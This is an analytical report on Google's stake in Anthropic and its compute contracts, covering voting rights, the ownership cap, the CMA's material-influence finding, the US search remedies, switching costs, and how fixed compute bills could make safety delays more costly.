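Adding some of the extra TPU capacity to the minimum could bring the total to $200 billion, if Google supplied about $79 billion of the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay. But the periods don't match, and no source breaks the total down this way. Anthropic would also owe much of that money only if the providers delivered the capacity. The better figure for what Anthropic must pay Google whether or not it uses the computers is $121.3 billion, because it comes from Anthropic's prospectus, and Anthropic is legally responsible for the prospectus's accuracy.

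## What the arrangement means for Anthropic's independence

Google has almost no formal power over Anthropic, but Anthropic relies on it for chips, sales and money. A supplier can't replace directors, as a shareholder with enough votes can, but it can make some of its customer's decisions very expensive, sometimes without meaning to.

### Votes and board seats

Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and the CMA found in 2024 that they did not entitle Google to a board seat. Since the November 2026 offering, Google's shares have been Class N shares. According to Anthropic's prospectus, these have the same financial rights as its ordinary Class A shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. Lichtenberg reported that Google held 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering.

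Google can't vote its Class N shares, but they generally become voting shares if it sells them to an unrelated buyer.

Even that buyer would have limited power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors. On other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely. The Trust may therefore constrain the founders less than it appears to, but none of these arrangements gives Google a vote.

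Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google.

### The 14.99% cap

Google's financing agreement limits its ownership of Anthropic to 14.99%, according to Zinner, but Google can waive the limit, so it gives Anthropic little protection. The limit may exist mainly for Google's benefit, perhaps to avoid legal or accounting rules for larger shareholders, though no source gives the reason.

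The cap also limits shares rather than money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if Google's $10 billion purchase at the offering had taken it over the threshold, Google would have received fewer shares and a note for the rest of its money.

Google may be further from the cap than 13.4% suggests. Amazon has a similar cap of 12%, yet it held 14.6% of the stock after the offering. The contracts probably count ownership differently, for example by including shares that employees have not yet received.

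### How the CMA tested for influence

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if two businesses have stopped being distinct. The lowest level of control that qualifies is material influence, meaning the ability to materially affect how the other company runs its business, including its strategy and commercial goals. No fixed percentage of shares determines whether a company has material influence. The CMA considers the whole relationship and puts substance over legal form, so Google's lack of votes did not by itself rule out material influence.

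Under the CMA's guidance, an investor may also have influence because it could threaten to withdraw a loan, or because the company avoids strategies it expects the investor to dislike.

Google had no votes or board seats at Anthropic, so the CMA considered the side letter, which lets Google consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The companies last revised it in August 2024. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon's deal with Anthropic.

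The CMA accepted that such rights can give an investor influence but gave two reasons why they were probably not enough here. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy. The second reason is stronger, because rival cloud companies that invest in Anthropic may disagree about which cloud it should use but could easily agree that it should buy more computing.

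Google's expertise might also have given its advice unusual weight. The CMA noted that Amazon and other investors also had expertise, and it found no indication in the internal documents it read that Google was trying to steer Anthropic's policy.

In an earlier decision on Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral, the CMA had said that a computing contract could create material influence if the developer became dependent on the supplier. In Anthropic's case, it found that the company had arranged its computing supply to avoid depending on one provider. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, and Google was another source.

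Google sells access to Claude through Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models. Customers can also get Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or directly from Anthropic.

**Funding.** Anthropic had continued to raise money from a range of investors.

The internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical and about carrying out the computing and distribution agreements. The contracts did not require Google's consent to any course of action. On 19 November 2024 the CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, and that the CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

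### What the redactions hide

Besides the investment and computing figures, the CMA removed Google's percentage stake, two of the three items in its list of Google's rights under the side letter, and a paragraph of its reasoning on shareholder influence, all at the companies' request. Readers therefore can't check every step behind the published conclusion.

Google's share of Anthropic's 2023 compute is the most important unpublished figure, because the CMA relied on the split between suppliers when it found that Anthropic did not depend on a single one. In late October 2023, Anthropic reportedly still ran mainly on its own servers and Google's, so Google may have supplied more compute than Amazon that year. The CMA knew the figure and still found no material influence, so publishing it might weaken the case against dependence without changing the result.

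The CMA limited its finding to the information available at the time and to the partnership "in its current form". Since then, Google has invested roughly $30 billion more, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft rose from 32% of Anthropic's revenue in 2024 to 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. But Anthropic now has more suppliers and far more money of its own, so a new investigation would not necessarily end differently.

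The CMA would probably have less trouble with the turnover test. In 2024, Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million that the law then required. In the third quarter of 2026, just 1% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue would have been about £130 million.

### The US search case

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. That November, the US Justice Department proposed remedies that would have forced Google to sell its stakes in competing AI companies, including Anthropic.

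Anthropic opposed the sale. It told the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and its partner Microsoft an advantage. A forced sale of such a large stake could also have lowered the price at which Anthropic raised money from others. In March the department withdrew the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments. Mehta's remedies decision in September 2025 left Google's stake in place.

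The case also made the size of Google's stake public. Court disclosures showed a stake of about 14%, without voting rights, according to Allocations, a fund services company. The *New York Times*, which obtained the documents, reported that Google had no board seat or board observer and could own no more than 15%, so some form of the cap existed well before the 2026 agreement.

Google's stake was slightly smaller after the offering than in early 2025, despite its further investments. Anthropic had issued so many shares to other investors that Google had to keep buying to maintain its percentage.

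### The cost of switching

FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships of this kind could make it harder for an AI developer to change cloud providers or use several at once, citing contractual commitments, including exclusivity, and technical barriers. The staff called these points "areas to watch" and said that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from the part of the report on possible consequences, which they considered speculative.

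Anthropic can buy compute from other suppliers, but its minimum payments to Google can have an effect similar to exclusivity. Suppose Anthropic owes Google $16.5 billion in 2029, the average yearly minimum, and another supplier offers the same computing for $12 billion. If Anthropic switches, it pays the $12 billion and still owes Google the full $16.5 billion. The cheaper supplier can therefore compete only for computing that Anthropic needs beyond what the minimum covers.

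The technical barriers come from differences between chips. Engineers have to adapt their programs to each chip's memory, instructions and links to other chips. A program that divides a model efficiently among TPUs may run slowly on Amazon's Trainium until someone reworks it.

Anthropic has already done much of this work. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in 2023 that Anthropic would not be exclusive to any provider, only weeks after the company had turned to Amazon. Anthropic now runs on Trainium, TPUs and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. It manages them "as a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The prospectus is better evidence than Amodei's remark because it describes machines in use.

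Software that runs on any chip is useful only if other chips are available. Anthropic can easily move individual jobs away from Google, but it can't move all of Google's share at once. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic tomorrow, Amazon and Microsoft probably could not replace that capacity for months or longer, because other customers already use most of their machines.

The payments to Google also understate Anthropic's reliance on Google's chip designs. Rijo puts Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom at $161.2 billion. Since Broadcom helps Google develop TPUs, much of the leased equipment is probably TPUs. Leasing from Broadcom does not help Anthropic if Google's next chip is late or disappointing.

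### What a supplier can learn

The FTC staff also found that the partnerships give cloud providers access to sensitive information that their competitors may not have, including details of models and development methods, confidential work on chips, the developer's finances, and figures on customers' use and revenue. The staff warned that a cloud provider could use this information to build competing products. Google may not have had access to all of it.

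Google learns about Anthropic's business partly through its role as a supplier. To plan a data centre, Google has to know roughly how much computing Anthropic will need and when, and it might infer from a sudden large order that Anthropic is about to train a bigger model. Google's marketplace also bills customers for Claude, so Google knows what they pay. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms and may gain insights that help them compete with it.

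The CMA treated the frequent technical contact between the companies as a sign that Google was not directing Anthropic's commercial policy. That is reasonable for a test of control, but technical contact is a greater concern for confidentiality than discussing strategy, because engineers may reveal how Anthropic builds and runs its models. Contracts can limit who at Google sees such information, but no public document shows how well any limits work.

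Anthropic also warns that cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, including competitors they have invested in. If chips are scarce, Google may have to choose between allocating them to Gemini and allocating them to Claude.

### Leaving the contract

According to Zinner, Anthropic can end its computing agreement with Google only if Google seriously breaches it and then fails to fix the breach. A better price elsewhere or lower demand for Claude would not be enough. A dispute over safety or a conflict of interest would count only if Google had also broken the contract.

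Outsiders can't tell what counts as a serious breach. Rijo's account of the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's October filing includes financing agreements with Google but no cloud contract.

Zinner reports the same rule for Amazon and Microsoft, so these terms are not a special concession to Google. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is different. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. That contract is easier to leave, but Anthropic could also lose the capacity within three months. A long commitment to Google gives it more assurance of supply.

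Anthropic can therefore buy from other suppliers, but it must keep paying Google. The 2023 contract was far smaller and would have been much easier to outgrow. The current contract lasts until July 2033, when the chips Anthropic planned around in 2026 will be old.

### Safety decisions

Fixed computing bills can make caution more expensive. Suppose Anthropic delays a model for more safety tests and loses $2 billion in sales. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if Anthropic paid only for the computing it used, it might save $1.1 billion and lose $0.9 billion overall. If the whole bill is fixed, it loses the full $2 billion. It could recover some of the idle chips' value by using them for research, but it would still owe the whole bill.

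The investor Mitchell Green of Lead Edge Capital said before the offering that Anthropic must grow substantially to meet its computing commitments, according to EconoTimes. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reports critics' view that being a public company will test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Neither argument is specifically about Google, but its contract adds to both pressures. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and indicates that the company would not slow the development of its most capable models unless the rest of the industry did too.

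Anthropic's savings reduce the pressure. Mowshowitz estimated in October that it had $131 billion, enough to cover nearly eight years of average minimum payments to Google, so it could easily afford to delay a model by a few months. A lasting fall in sales would be much harder to survive, because its total computing commitments are roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's estimate.

Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Google has conflicting interests in Anthropic's safety decisions. If Anthropic held back a model, Google's shares in Anthropic might lose value, but Gemini would face less competition.

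Google can postpone part of its remaining financing if Anthropic's revenue falls short, so a long delay for safety reasons could cost Anthropic some of that financing as well as sales. The effect would probably be small, given Anthropic's cash, and there is no public evidence that Google has tried to influence a safety decision.

Anthropic told the CMA in August 2024 that it does not base its commercial strategy on how its decisions might affect its investors' businesses. The CMA's review of internal documents supports this as far as it went, but the CMA was examining commercial policy rather than safety. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warns that its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's contracts with Google can make a decision more expensive even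 if Anthropic ignores Google's interests when making it.
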